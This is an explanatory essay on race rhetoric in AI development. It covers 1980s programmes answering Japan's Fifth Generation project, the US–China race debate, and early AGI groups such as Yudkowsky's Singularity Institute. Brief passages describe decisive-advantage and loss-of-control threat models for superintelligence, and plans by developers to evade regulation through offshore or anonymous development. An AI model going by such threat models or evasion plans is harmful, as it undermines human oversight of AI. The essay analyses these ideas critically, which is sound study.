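# Race framing in artificial intelligence: how fear of rival programmes has been used to mobilise researchers and governments, and what it does to research and safety

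## What a race frame claims and what it asks people to do

Race framing in artificial intelligence (AI) means describing AI development as a contest that the first to arrive will win, and using that description to argue for haste. Politicians, officials, company heads and researchers have all done it. In the 1980s, Western speakers feared Japan as the rival. In American debate today the rival is usually China, and within the industry it is often another company. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan is titled "Winning the Race", and its opening sentence describes the United States as competing for "global dominance". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), treats that idea as central to the administration's turn towards deregulation.

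People who study AI safety care about talk of a race because a developer in a hurry may test less. Such talk may cause developers to hurry even when there is no race, though a real race may also do so without any talk.

### The five parts of a race frame

A speaker who uses a full race frame names a rival (a state, agency, company or laboratory), a prize, a finish line, and an estimate of how little time remains. The speaker then demands something of the listener, such as joining or funding the effort, lifting a regulation, keeping results secret, or dropping a precaution.

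Suppose the head of a university laboratory writes to a minister: "Norland's state laboratory is two years from a machine that designs computer chips without engineers. The country that builds it first will own the chip industry for good. Fund us this spring, and let us skip the outside safety review." In this race, Norland is the rival, the chip industry is the prize, the working machine is the finish line, and the deadline is two years away. The laboratory head uses the race to demand money and an exemption from the safety review.

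Removing any of the letter's five parts weakens it. If Norland has no such laboratory, the only harm from the review is delay. If the second country to build the machine would sell just as many chips, coming second is only a disappointment. If such machines will improve by small steps for decades, with each side copying the other, a three-month review would shorten the lead by three months but would not lose the whole industry. If Norland is twenty years away, there is time for the review and several more. Without its last sentence, the letter is only a forecast, and the minister might respond with money, a treaty proposal or a polite reply. Even with all five parts, the exemption needs a separate argument, because skipping the review helps only if the review would cause the country to lose the race and the unreviewed machine works.

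Speakers seldom supply all five parts. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in May 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. He named a rival and made a demand, but left listeners to fill in the rest. The finish line is the easiest part to leave out, and it is the subject of Arbel and Tokson's main objection. They point out that the space race ended with a flag on the Moon, whereas military AI capabilities keep accumulating with no fixed endpoint.

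### What winning would mean

The modest version of the prize is a first-mover advantage, a benefit that goes to whoever develops or deploys a technology first. In some markets it lasts, typically because a product becomes more useful as more people join it, so latecomers struggle to attract users. Arbel and Tokson see few such network effects in AI products, and they argue that the knowledge behind these products leaks. Their best example is o1, the first of OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods when it released o1 in September 2024, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades, because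 they depend on factories and manufacturing skill that nobody can copy from a paper.

In the extreme version, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. The argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work as well as people can, though definitions vary by speaker. Such a system could do AI research and produce a better system, which would do the research faster, and so on, until the leader had a superintelligence, far beyond human ability, while the runner-up still had an ordinary system. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report some analysts' fear that the leader might then find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing could get through, and so neutralise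 the adversary's nuclear deterrent. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence had devised them, and other analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI could give a durable lead, but they doubt it would, because returns on research usually diminish and hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck. *The Great AI Game*, a July 2026 paper from oiip, a Vienna institute of international affairs, disagrees and calls the contest "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, though not for anyone else. The answer depends largely on whether a self-improving system would pull ahead faster than its methods leaked out, which nobody has measured. If it would not, a lead in AI would be like a lead in pharmaceuticals, which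 is valuable but not something governments normally suspend their rules for.

### Arms races, markets and the security dilemma

"Arms race" has a technical meaning that most uses of the phrase ignore. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), the defence analyst Paul Scharre applies to AI a definition that the political scientist Michael Wallace published in 1979. In an arms race, two or more states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent defence policies, their military spending must grow abnormally fast at the same time, and the rivalry, not domestic politics, must be driving the growth. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year in real terms and arms-race growth at above 10 percent, which may reach 20 or 25.

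Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about capability and interdependence, but that AI does not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the American defence budget for 2020 included $5 billion for AI research and development, about 0.7 percent of the total. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent. This argument is weaker than it looks, because Wallace's test concerns the growth of spending and these figures show its level. A small budget line can still grow at 25 percent a year. But the figures do show that military AI had not reshaped the defence budget as a whole, whereas the battleship and missile races did.

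Most of the money in AI is private. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* observes that profit drives the leading companies, most of which are not building weapons, and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats military and corporate races separately, but finds that both put pressure on participants to build and deploy quickly in order to survive. The remedies differ because companies in one country share a government that can bind them all to the same rule, while rival states do not. A speaker who treats the two races as one can present a company's commercial interest as a matter of national survival. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls this fusion a "critical asset" for American AI firms.

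Scharre prefers to describe military AI as a security dilemma, a situation in which one side's defensive steps look threatening to the other and provoke the same steps in return. He takes this definition from a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. In his example, one army uses automation to take people out of its decisions and speed them up, its adversary does the same to keep pace, and both end up with less control over their forces and no advantage over each other. Something similar happened with poison gas in the First World War, when fear of French research helped to spur Germany's programme and both armies suffered for little military gain. The political scientist Charles Glaser adds that making a rival less secure is not bad in itself, since it may deter an attack. The harm comes from how the rival reacts, and even so, arming is the rational choice in some situations.

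Each side in a security dilemma acts on what it believes about the other, so talk of a race can help cause the dilemma. Arbel and Tokson argue that the race metaphor "manufactures" the dilemma it describes. They say that each round of investment leaders justify by the race looks like aggression to foreign governments, whose response is then taken as proof that the race was real. The mechanism is plausible, but they argue for it without documenting a case in which one government accelerated because of another's rhetoric rather than its spending or export controls.

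### Talk, conditions and behaviour

Claiming that there is a race, being under race conditions and behaving as if racing are three different things, and each can occur without the others. Race conditions exist when payoffs and positions reward speed, whether or not anyone speaks of a race. Racing behaviour means cutting tests, hiding results or releasing early. A laboratory head may talk of a race to raise money without changing anything in the laboratory. Two companies competing for the same customers may drop tests without ever mentioning a race.

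Programmes can rush without a rival. Scharre describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Government investigators found that "schedule pressures" had led the programme to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline. So when an AI developer skips a test, that alone does not show that competition, let alone race rhetoric, was the reason.

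Critics of the American debate use the same distinction to argue that people are wrong about who is racing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length, wrote in 2025 that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction and in significant respects remained one, while the actual race to AGI was among mainly American companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agreed in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They observed that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many strong models were open for anyone to download. They would expect none of this in a real race between states. Writing with Rendall in October 2026, they still judge that China does not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

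Their account of incentives shows why race talk might still matter. They tentatively conclude that racing benefits a state only if its opponent races too. If so, a government's best move depends on what it believes about the other side, and a speech that convinces it that the rival is racing can change its decision without changing the payoffs. Mathematical models of AI races also include how much safety a team gives up for speed and its enmity towards its rivals.

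The academic debate goes back to Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which shared the best-paper award at a new conference on AI and ethics. They sorted the dangers into three groups. Some come from the rhetoric alone, because talk of a race can crowd out careful deliberation and help to start a real one even if nobody is racing. Others come from an actual race, whoever wins it, and include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. The rest come from somebody winning, because the winner would hold a dangerous concentration of power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the rhetoric reflected real shifts, among them a scramble for scarce researchers and China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. They also looked for other ways of describing AI that would encourage collaboration.

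Later writers have not always kept the groups apart. Thilo Hagendorff cited the paper in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) and then wrote that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes precautions less likely. That may be true, but it assumes that narrative and reality have the same effect, which is an empirical question. Rendall and colleagues divide the dangers differently. They list three dangers of racing (being overtaken by a rival, setting off a war, and losing control of superintelligent machines) and treat rhetoric as something that could start the race.

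### Counting race language

In August 2020, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a first attempt to measure how common such language was. It searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019. CSET counted any description of AI as a race between two or more actors, including "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent", and sorted each use by whether its purpose was to motivate a change, explain the state of the world or criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose. The Americans who most often used the frame to motivate change came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Only the motivating uses include the demand for action that completes a race frame, so most of the uses CSET counted were a weaker kind of race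 language.

The larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, May 2021), began with 7.9 million articles that 325 American news, newswire and trade sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. A program then looked for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry", "battle" or "competition", and ran similar searches for three other frames.

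| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was easily the most common of the four frames, though about 97 percent of the articles used none of them. The share of articles using the competition frame fell after 2015 and then levelled off, but the number kept growing because AI coverage grew. If the 728 uses in 2020 made up 1.3 percent of that year's articles, there were about 56,000 articles in 2020 alone, nearly half of the nine-year total.

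The counts are rough. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles by hand and found six that the search had missed, which they described as few. At that rate, the search would have missed about 3,000 articles across the whole corpus, nearly as many as the 3,207 in which the program found any frame. The search may also have counted articles it shouldn't have. Three press-release services (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) account for about 30 percent of the uses of the Competition frame, and a search of this kind could plausibly count a company's promise to help its customers beat the competition. Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge that the frame mixes business rivalry with geopolitics, and suggest that later work separate them. Their sources also excluded *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*.

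Nobody seems to have repeated the count, which stops two years before the release of ChatGPT. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes large-scale study of AI discourse as still relatively small. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as a theme in the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, where one company head warned against copying China's approach to regulation, but it is a close reading of testimony, not a count. Rendall and colleagues write that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States and cite prominent examples, including a congressional advisory commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Those examples show that powerful people talk this way, but any estimate of how much more often they do so than in 2020 rests on impression.

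## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Western programmes it was used to justify

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Engineers had named the earlier generations after their parts: vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, then chips that held a whole processor. MITI instead defined the fifth as machines that would reason with stored knowledge and that people with no training could talk to. Within three years the United States, Britain and the European Community had large computing programmes of their own, which their supporters justified by pointing to Japan. The results on both sides are now known.

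### What Japan planned and what it had

Work began in April 1982 at a new body, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), under Kazuhiro Fuchi, who came from a government laboratory. ICOT built its plans around logic programming, which Alain Colmerauer in Marseilles and Robert Kowalski in London had invented. A logic program consists of facts ("Aiko is Ken's mother") and rules ("your mother's mother is your grandmother") rather than the list of steps in an ordinary program, and the computer answers questions by chaining the facts and rules together. Each link in the chain is one logical inference. A hard question can have millions of possible chains, so ICOT wanted parallel machines, whose many processors could follow many chains at once. *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (Gaines, 1984) gives ICOT's targets. A first machine would make 30,000 inferences a second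 by the end of 1983, and a parallel one, due in late 1984, would eventually make a billion.

ICOT's staff was small for such a plan. McCarthy (1983), in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, counted about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, whom Fuchi had borrowed from Japanese computer companies for three years. ICOT planned to grow, but in 1983 it was a tiny part of Japan's computer effort. John McCarthy had invented Lisp, the standard programming language of American AI research, and he worked on giving computers common sense. When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on that problem, the answer was "no-one". He had little doubt that ICOT would build its parallel machines, which he considered straightforward engineering. But he doubted that it could make computers process knowledge intelligently within ten years, because that depended partly on scientific discoveries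 that nobody could schedule. ICOT also had not said how intelligent the machines were supposed to be.

Western observers disagreed about what Japan wanted from the project. McCarthy saw it as an attempt to stop copying foreign technology and win some scientific respect. Gaines traced the project to a coming surplus of chips that only household consumers could absorb, and only if computers became much easier to use. Robert Cooper, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), thought the main motive was machine translation, because the language barrier put Japan at a constant disadvantage. All three explanations gave American companies a reason to expect more competition, but none implied that the first country to build a fifth-generation computer would keep the market for good.

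The Fifth Generation was often confused with another Japanese programme, an eight-year project that MITI had started in January 1982 to build very fast conventional supercomputers, the kind that scientists use for weather models and weapons calculations. Gaines complained that much of the press had lumped the two together. The confusion mattered because Japan was already a serious competitor in conventional machines but had almost no record in AI, and a reader who confused the programmes could easily conclude that it was about to take the lead in AI. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1985), in *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*, listed an NEC supercomputer due in March 1985 with a top speed of 1,300 million operations a second, compared with 1,000 million for the American Cray-2, due a few months later. Half of the integrated circuits in Cray's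 existing machines came from Japan.

### Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning

Edward Feigenbaum, who had many contacts in Japan, led one of the main American groups working on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. In 1983 he and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They argued that "knowledge engineering", the building of such systems, would dominate computing by the 1990s, that Japan would largely meet its goals, and that America would fall behind unless it organised a similar effort. The book contained nearly all the elements of a race frame, with Japan as the rival, the computer industry as the prize, and about ten years to act.

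McCarthy agreed that expert systems had begun to produce results that companies would pay for, but he objected in part to the tone of the debate. He wrote that Western computer scientists were using the Japanese announcement to spur on their colleagues and governments, in "apocalyptic language" that suggested only one country's computer industry could survive. He blamed this language, in notes at the end of his draft, on a journalistic convention of threatening readers with death to keep their attention.

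McCarthy's other objection was about how discoveries happen. If the remaining work in AI was mostly engineering, a country with a large, well-organised programme could expect to finish first, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right to worry. McCarthy thought new ideas were more likely to be decisive. Apollo's managers could pursue everything in their plan and cut everything else because they could foresee every step to the Moon landing. In AI, nobody could tell which research would prove relevant, so the same ruthlessness would be disastrous. He thought Feigenbaum and McCorduck were suitably cautious about this. He feared that a single government plan would go to whichever group had the best political skills, and he wanted funders to judge researchers' own proposals instead.

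McCarthy also complained, without giving figures, that too many students in the United States and Britain were already leaving basic research. He attributed this loss, which is sometimes the first harm people blame on race talk, to "the hope of quick applications". Expert systems would have raised that hope even without Japan.

### The programmes and their budgets

| Programme | Period | Money | Who paid |
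|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | $400 million | Government |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | DARPA |
| MCC (United States) | First eight years from 1983 | $300 million | Member companies |
| Alvey Programme (Britain) | Five years from 1983 | £350 million | Government £200 million, industry £150 million |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | Five years from 1984 | 1.5 billion European currency units | Half the Community, half industry |

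The largest American response was Strategic Computing, a DARPA programme to develop computer chips, parallel computers and AI software together and combine them into intelligent machines. The main account is Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA commissioned the book but later withdrew its funding, and the historians finished without it. The book's total for the programme, $1,000,417,775.68, comes from DARPA accounts that Alex Roland obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The total is less exact than it looks because the accounts do not distinguish money committed from money spent. Secret funds also moved in and out of the budget, though a former DARPA manager guessed that these roughly cancelled out.

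Strategic Computing's billion dollars came on top of DARPA's existing computing budget. The office that had funded most of DARPA's work on AI and computer networks had $82 million in 1982, and Strategic Computing cost more than that office had spent in its first twenty years. It also cost two and a half times as much as the Japanese project, though its scope was broader. Yet the original proposal had justified its size by warning that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology.

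The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a private consortium. William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, called industry leaders to a meeting in Florida in early 1982, partly because Michael Dertouzos of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had been warning company presidents about Japan. Nineteen companies had joined by the time MCC opened in September 1983. Their researchers worked together on chip packaging, software, computer design and computer-aided manufacturing. The $300 million in the table averages about $37 million a year. Roland and Shiman also put MCC's 1985 research budget at nearly $70 million, so either spending varied widely or the two figures cover different things. Congress helped in 1984 by reducing the damages companies would face if a court found that joint research had broken competition law.

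In Britain, a government committee under John Alvey reported in 1982, and the programme named after him funded work on chips, software engineering, expert systems and easier ways of using computers. ESPRIT funded similar work across the European Community. Gaines, who was well placed to see the change, wrote in 1984 that Western research had "quickly reoriented to match the Japanese program", and cited the British report. But the resemblance between the programmes is weaker evidence of motive than the American record, in which the official who won support for the US programme later described how he did it.

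### How much of Strategic Computing was due to Japan

The idea came from Robert Kahn, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget grew. George Heilmeier, an earlier director, had cut back basic AI research in the mid-1970s, and Kahn wanted to undo the damage. He also believed that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for major advances. Kahn put his plan to Cooper in the autumn of 1981, as Japan was unveiling the Fifth Generation, but he had already been asking for more money for two years.

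In September 1982 Kahn wrote a first proposal for a programme costing $648 million to $730 million over six years. He justified the spending by competition with Japan, arguing that it had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade and might do the same in AI, "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May 1983 he had a new draft, with more military uses, in which the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival. The plan still rested on chips, computer designs and AI, so the choice of rival had probably not determined its contents.

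Japan became part of the argument again when Cooper needed votes in Congress. He and Kahn adjusted their case to each audience. With computer scientists they began with money for laboratories and equipment, and with the armed services they stressed weapons. Congress cared most about Japan. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". He said Japan had already hurt the American car industry and computers would be next. Cooper was asking for $50 million for the first year, and Battista recommended substantially more. Feigenbaum, who had long received DARPA money, also testified to Congress and suggested DARPA as an agency that could meet the challenge.

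Cooper did not share the alarm. He and Kahn had returned from Japan thinking that the Japanese were far behind in AI and had chosen the wrong technical path. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later told the historians. He said that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress, and had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for it. The admission is unflattering and fits the drafts, though Cooper was speaking years after the event and may have enjoyed making himself sound cunning. Congress approved the programme, and President Reagan signed the appropriation on 8 December 1983.

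Some of the people who raised the alarm were sincere. Dertouzos said that when he heard of the Japanese plan he "got on the horn and started screaming", and he seems to have meant it. Battista based his argument on losses that American industry had really suffered. Cooper's argument worked because his listeners already had these losses in mind.

The defence build-up may have mattered just as much. Reagan came to office intending to double the defence budget in five years, and Cooper sat on the board that helped to plan the increase. DARPA could probably have obtained some new money for computing even without MITI's announcement. But Congress resisted the build-up more strongly after Reagan's first year, especially in the House of Representatives, where the Democrats had a majority. An economic threat from Japan could persuade members who were tired of hearing about the Soviet Union. Roland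 and Shiman name four causes: Kahn's belief that the technology was ripe, Reagan's spending, the Japanese announcement, and the working relationship between Kahn and Cooper. They consider it futile to ask whether the programme would have happened without any one of these. The record does support the narrower conclusion that fear of Japan made an already wanted programme easier to get through Congress and perhaps larger.

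### What the money did to research

Strategic Computing was funded with new money, so it did not have to take funds from existing projects. It affected research mainly through what DARPA had promised to deliver.

Kahn wanted to strengthen the underlying technology and let uses emerge from it. Cooper believed that Congress and the armed services would pay only for things they could picture. While Kahn was in hospital in the late summer of 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a chip designer who had recently joined DARPA, rewrite the plan. The new version had an application for each service: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a battle-management system for the Navy. The applications would determine what the AI software had to do, which would determine the kinds of computer DARPA needed and, in turn, the chips. The list of AI topics shrank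 from sixteen in September 1982 to four: vision, speech, natural language and expert systems. Reasoning, a separate topic on Kahn's first list, was not among the four, so DARPA gave the subject McCarthy had asked about no more prominence than ICOT did.

DARPA planned for its Autonomous Land Vehicle to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, navigate by landmarks, avoid obstacles, inspect a target and report back. Planners estimated that it would need an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply rules 7,000 times a second. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The vision system would need to carry out at least 10 billion instructions a second, when existing computers managed 30 to 40 million. The hardware also had to fit in a few cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

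Clint Kelly, who ran the applications, asked experienced vision researchers what schedule would be reasonable. He thought their answers too cautious and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and they settled on a schedule that Kelly still thought too easy and the researchers still thought too hard. DARPA then hired the aerospace company Martin Marietta to build the vehicle for $10.6 million over three and a half years. Universities supplied much of the vision research. Roland and Shiman's book covers the public trials in a part called "The Tyranny of the Demonstration".

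DARPA had been pushing AI towards demonstrations since the 1970s, for reasons unrelated to Japan. Heilmeier demanded practical results from every project. At the start of that decade about 60 percent of the computing office's money went to basic research and 40 percent to applied work, and by the end of his tenure in 1977 the proportions had roughly reversed. Race talk later brought in a large sum under a director who also wanted applications, so its influence on the turn towards demonstrations is hard to separate from his.

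Universities gained money under the new programme, though their share of DARPA's computing budget fell. They had received most of that budget before, whereas in the May 1983 draft Kahn set aside only 25 to 30 percent of the new programme for them. That came to between $170 million and $205 million over the first phase, a large sum for the field. The Office of Technology Assessment put all federal spending on research into new computer designs at $17.6 million in 1982, including $12 million from the Department of Defense. It also found that universities could not afford the equipment to develop a design far enough to measure its performance. Strategic Computing helped with this by supporting MOSIS, a service that manufactured experimental chips for researchers and students. Conway had taught a course at MIT in which students designed a chip, submitted the design electronically and received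 the chip within weeks.

In 1984 a Pentagon panel endorsed DARPA's programme, which had already started, but two members added a dissent. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, president of the defence research company MITRE, thought DARPA was moving too fast and doubted that AI was as ready as the agency claimed. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody could yet solve.

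### The objections of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

The strongest public opposition to Strategic Computing came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which began in October 1981 as an electronic discussion among staff at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto who were worried about nuclear war. Its members objected to the programme's purpose. They argued that because military applications drove the whole plan, even a researcher working on chips or theories of vision would be helping to build autonomous weapons. They expected the reconnaissance vehicle to become a robot tank, and asked how its computer would recognise friendly soldiers, or women and children in its path.

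They also considered the software too unreliable for the job. Severo Ornstein, one of the group's leading members, described AI as "full of false promises and hype". The group feared above all that DARPA's work would end up in Reagan's planned missile defence, the Strategic Defense Initiative, where a software error might start a nuclear war. Roland and Shiman found no evidence that one programme was a cover for the other, although the two had similar names and appeared in the same year, and DARPA housed some of the missile work. Cooper privately thought that missile defence would not work, and helped to move the missile work out of his agency.

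CPSR had little effect on Strategic Computing, and its opposition improved the programme's reputation in the Pentagon. Most researchers doubted DARPA's claims but applied for the money anyway. One told a conference in 1985 that the programme was already a success, because "We've got the money." Nothing in Roland and Shiman's account suggests that DARPA dropped a safety precaution for fear of Japan. DARPA also never produced an autonomous weapon capable enough to show whether CPSR's fears about such weapons were justified.

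### What each side had by 1993

Japan's project ended first. In June 1992 *The New York Times* reported that the government had spent $400 million on it and missed many of its goals (the article is reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Japanese computer companies had little use for the technology, because the industry had moved in another direction while ICOT kept to its plan. Fuchi said that critics had called the project reckless at the start and now attacked it for failing to reach such grand goals. The project did train hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

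Strategic Computing did not produce intelligent machines either. DARPA never got the general-purpose expert system it had hoped to adapt to any task. Computer vision improved much less than planned, even with faster hardware. DARPA cancelled the Autonomous Land Vehicle, and the pilot's assistant ended before it became the companion its designers had imagined. Automatic budget cuts in the mid-1980s also hurt the programme, while Reagan protected missile defence from them. By the end of the decade, DARPA was steering its computing research towards fast numerical calculation.

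The successes were narrower. Speech recognition and natural-language programs met or exceeded the goals set in 1983. The Navy used two expert systems from the programme for planning and analysis. A logistics program called DART helped to organise transport for the 1991 Gulf War, and Roland and Shiman report, without endorsing it, the claim that DART repaid everything DARPA spent on AI during the programme. The programme also helped to prove that computers with thousands of processors could do useful work. Thinking Machines, which built the best-known of these computers, went bankrupt in 1994.

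The American lead in AI and software engineering grew during the decade, and Roland and Shiman write that anyone who saw Strategic Computing as the answer to the Fifth Generation could call it a great success. They also credit many other programmes and companies, and note that some of Strategic Computing's own supporters thought Japan had already taken the wrong approach before the United States responded. If those supporters were right, the United States would probably have kept its lead in AI without the programme.

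Both sides had also overlooked the personal computer. When Kahn was planning in the early 1980s, most professionals still regarded personal computers with contempt. Companies competing to sell them eventually spent far more on research and development than DARPA's billion dollars. Strategic Computing ended without announcement on 30 June 1993, and Congress never asked DARPA to account for what it had promised ten years earlier.

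## How AI laboratories recruited against a feared rival

DARPA's managers had used fear of Japan to win votes in Congress. From about 2000, small groups that hoped to build AGI made a similar argument to programmers, wealthy donors and researchers who already had good jobs. They said that somebody would build AGI regardless, and that the most likely builder was dangerous or careless, so people who cared about the outcome should build it first.

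This argument attracts people whom an AGI project would otherwise struggle to hire. A researcher who thinks AGI could kill everyone has a reason to refuse the job. If she also thinks someone will build it anyway, refusing only leaves the work to people who worry less. The argument also helps persuade donors to give soon, because a laboratory that must finish first needs money right away.

### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

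In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a twenty-year-old self-taught writer on AI, explained how he meant to bring about a machine more intelligent than any human, an event he called the Singularity. He proposed a charity to pursue it, the Singularity Institute, which opened in July 2000. Its programmers would write a "seed AI" that would start out less intelligent than a person but be able to redesign itself repeatedly until it overtook people.

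Yudkowsky wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule, because he expected armies to turn nanotechnology into weapons that could wipe out humanity. He estimated that, without any special effort, nanotechnology had an even chance of arriving by 2010, while AI would come around 2020. He concluded that somebody had to speed AI up by about ten years. He set 2010 as the target and said 2005 would be better.

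Because the race was between AI and nanotechnology, there was no rival laboratory with which to agree a slower pace. Yudkowsky could have campaigned for limits on nanotechnology, but one of his rules was to avoid getting drawn into politics. He asked for programmers and money instead. He thought $100,000 would start the project, with $300,000 on hand to keep it running for three years. With $100 million to $1 billion, the Institute might even beat the deadline, and he hoped it would become "the charity of choice for every technomillionaire".

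The deadline made him less demanding about the result. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* quotes a passage from the same period in which he gave humanity at most a 30 percent chance of surviving to a Singularity and asked readers whether they saw "why I'm not being picky" about the kind he would accept. He also feared that the Institute's directors would lose their nerve at the last minute and insist on safeguards he considered unworkable, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

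But Eliezer Yudkowsky also worked on safety. In June 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length study of how to design an AI that would benefit people without harming them. He was more hostile to outside control, and in the study's table of contents he put minus signs beside regulation and "relinquishment", which means giving up the technology.

By September 2000, Yudkowsky was worried about other AI projects. In a mailing-list message that month, *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, he wrote that he trusted scientists' good intentions but was not "screamingly enthusiastic" about relying on the competence of whoever built the first AI. He thought coercion would make things worse, and that all he could do was write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to be first himself.

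Other people on these lists feared the military. One subscriber, J. R. Molloy, claimed that the US armed forces were spending millions on AI. Franklin Wayne Poley (2000) replied that this "could be a nightmare" if several militaries were racing and needed only money and a decade to overtake human intelligence. Samantha Atkins (2000) called such a short timescale "pretty unlikely". In October Molloy (2000) pointed to a robotics project with DARPA funding and guessed that it was a small visible part of a much larger effort. Such a guess is nearly impossible to refute, because whoever makes it can treat a lack of evidence as a sign of secrecy.

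James Rogers (2001) told the lists that the most advanced American targeting systems then in testing typically ran on old, slow processors, because those were already fast enough. He said engineers were running into the limits of materials and moving parts, so more computing power would help them little. Jimmy Wales, who was arguing with him, was thinking of computers twenty or thirty years later that would be thousands of times cheaper. Rogers's evidence about what armies were buying in 2001 could not settle what they would want in 2025.

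Anders Sandberg (2003) reminded members of the mailing lists that AI development would be a "first come, first win" contest only if an AI could greatly improve itself. He noted that they tended to assume a sudden transformation, though the improvement might plateau at a modest level.

### The fear of being noticed

An organisation that says it is about to transform the world may attract donors but alarm everyone else. In *The next 100 months* (1999), Yudkowsky's ideal was a Singularity that would arrive in an afternoon, with "No time to panic". In this scenario, the Singularity Institute's press release would describe its AI in technical jargon, and nobody would use the word "Singularity". Another subscriber, Bryan Moss, pointed out that the press release would probably contain the word anyway, because it was in the Institute's name.

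Yudkowsky conceded the point in his October 1999 reply. He wrote that a project that was too quiet would not get the resources it needed, while a louder one would frighten people who disliked technology. He leaned towards recruiting openly because he expected opponents to panic anyway and thought honesty was still the best policy.

Yudkowsky's group hoped politicians would ignore it, but in *The Plan to Singularity* he also planned for a ban. He proposed to keep copies of the work in several countries, to move to Australia or "if necessary, China", and to prepare for anonymous development if governments outlawed AI research. He also had a race argument against a ban. He thought there was "some slight chance" of dissuading legislators if they could see that it would only send the project overseas and hurt their own country's industry.

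The computer scientist Bill Hibbard thought this attitude to government was a fundamental error. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that safe AI would need the political process, and quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable".

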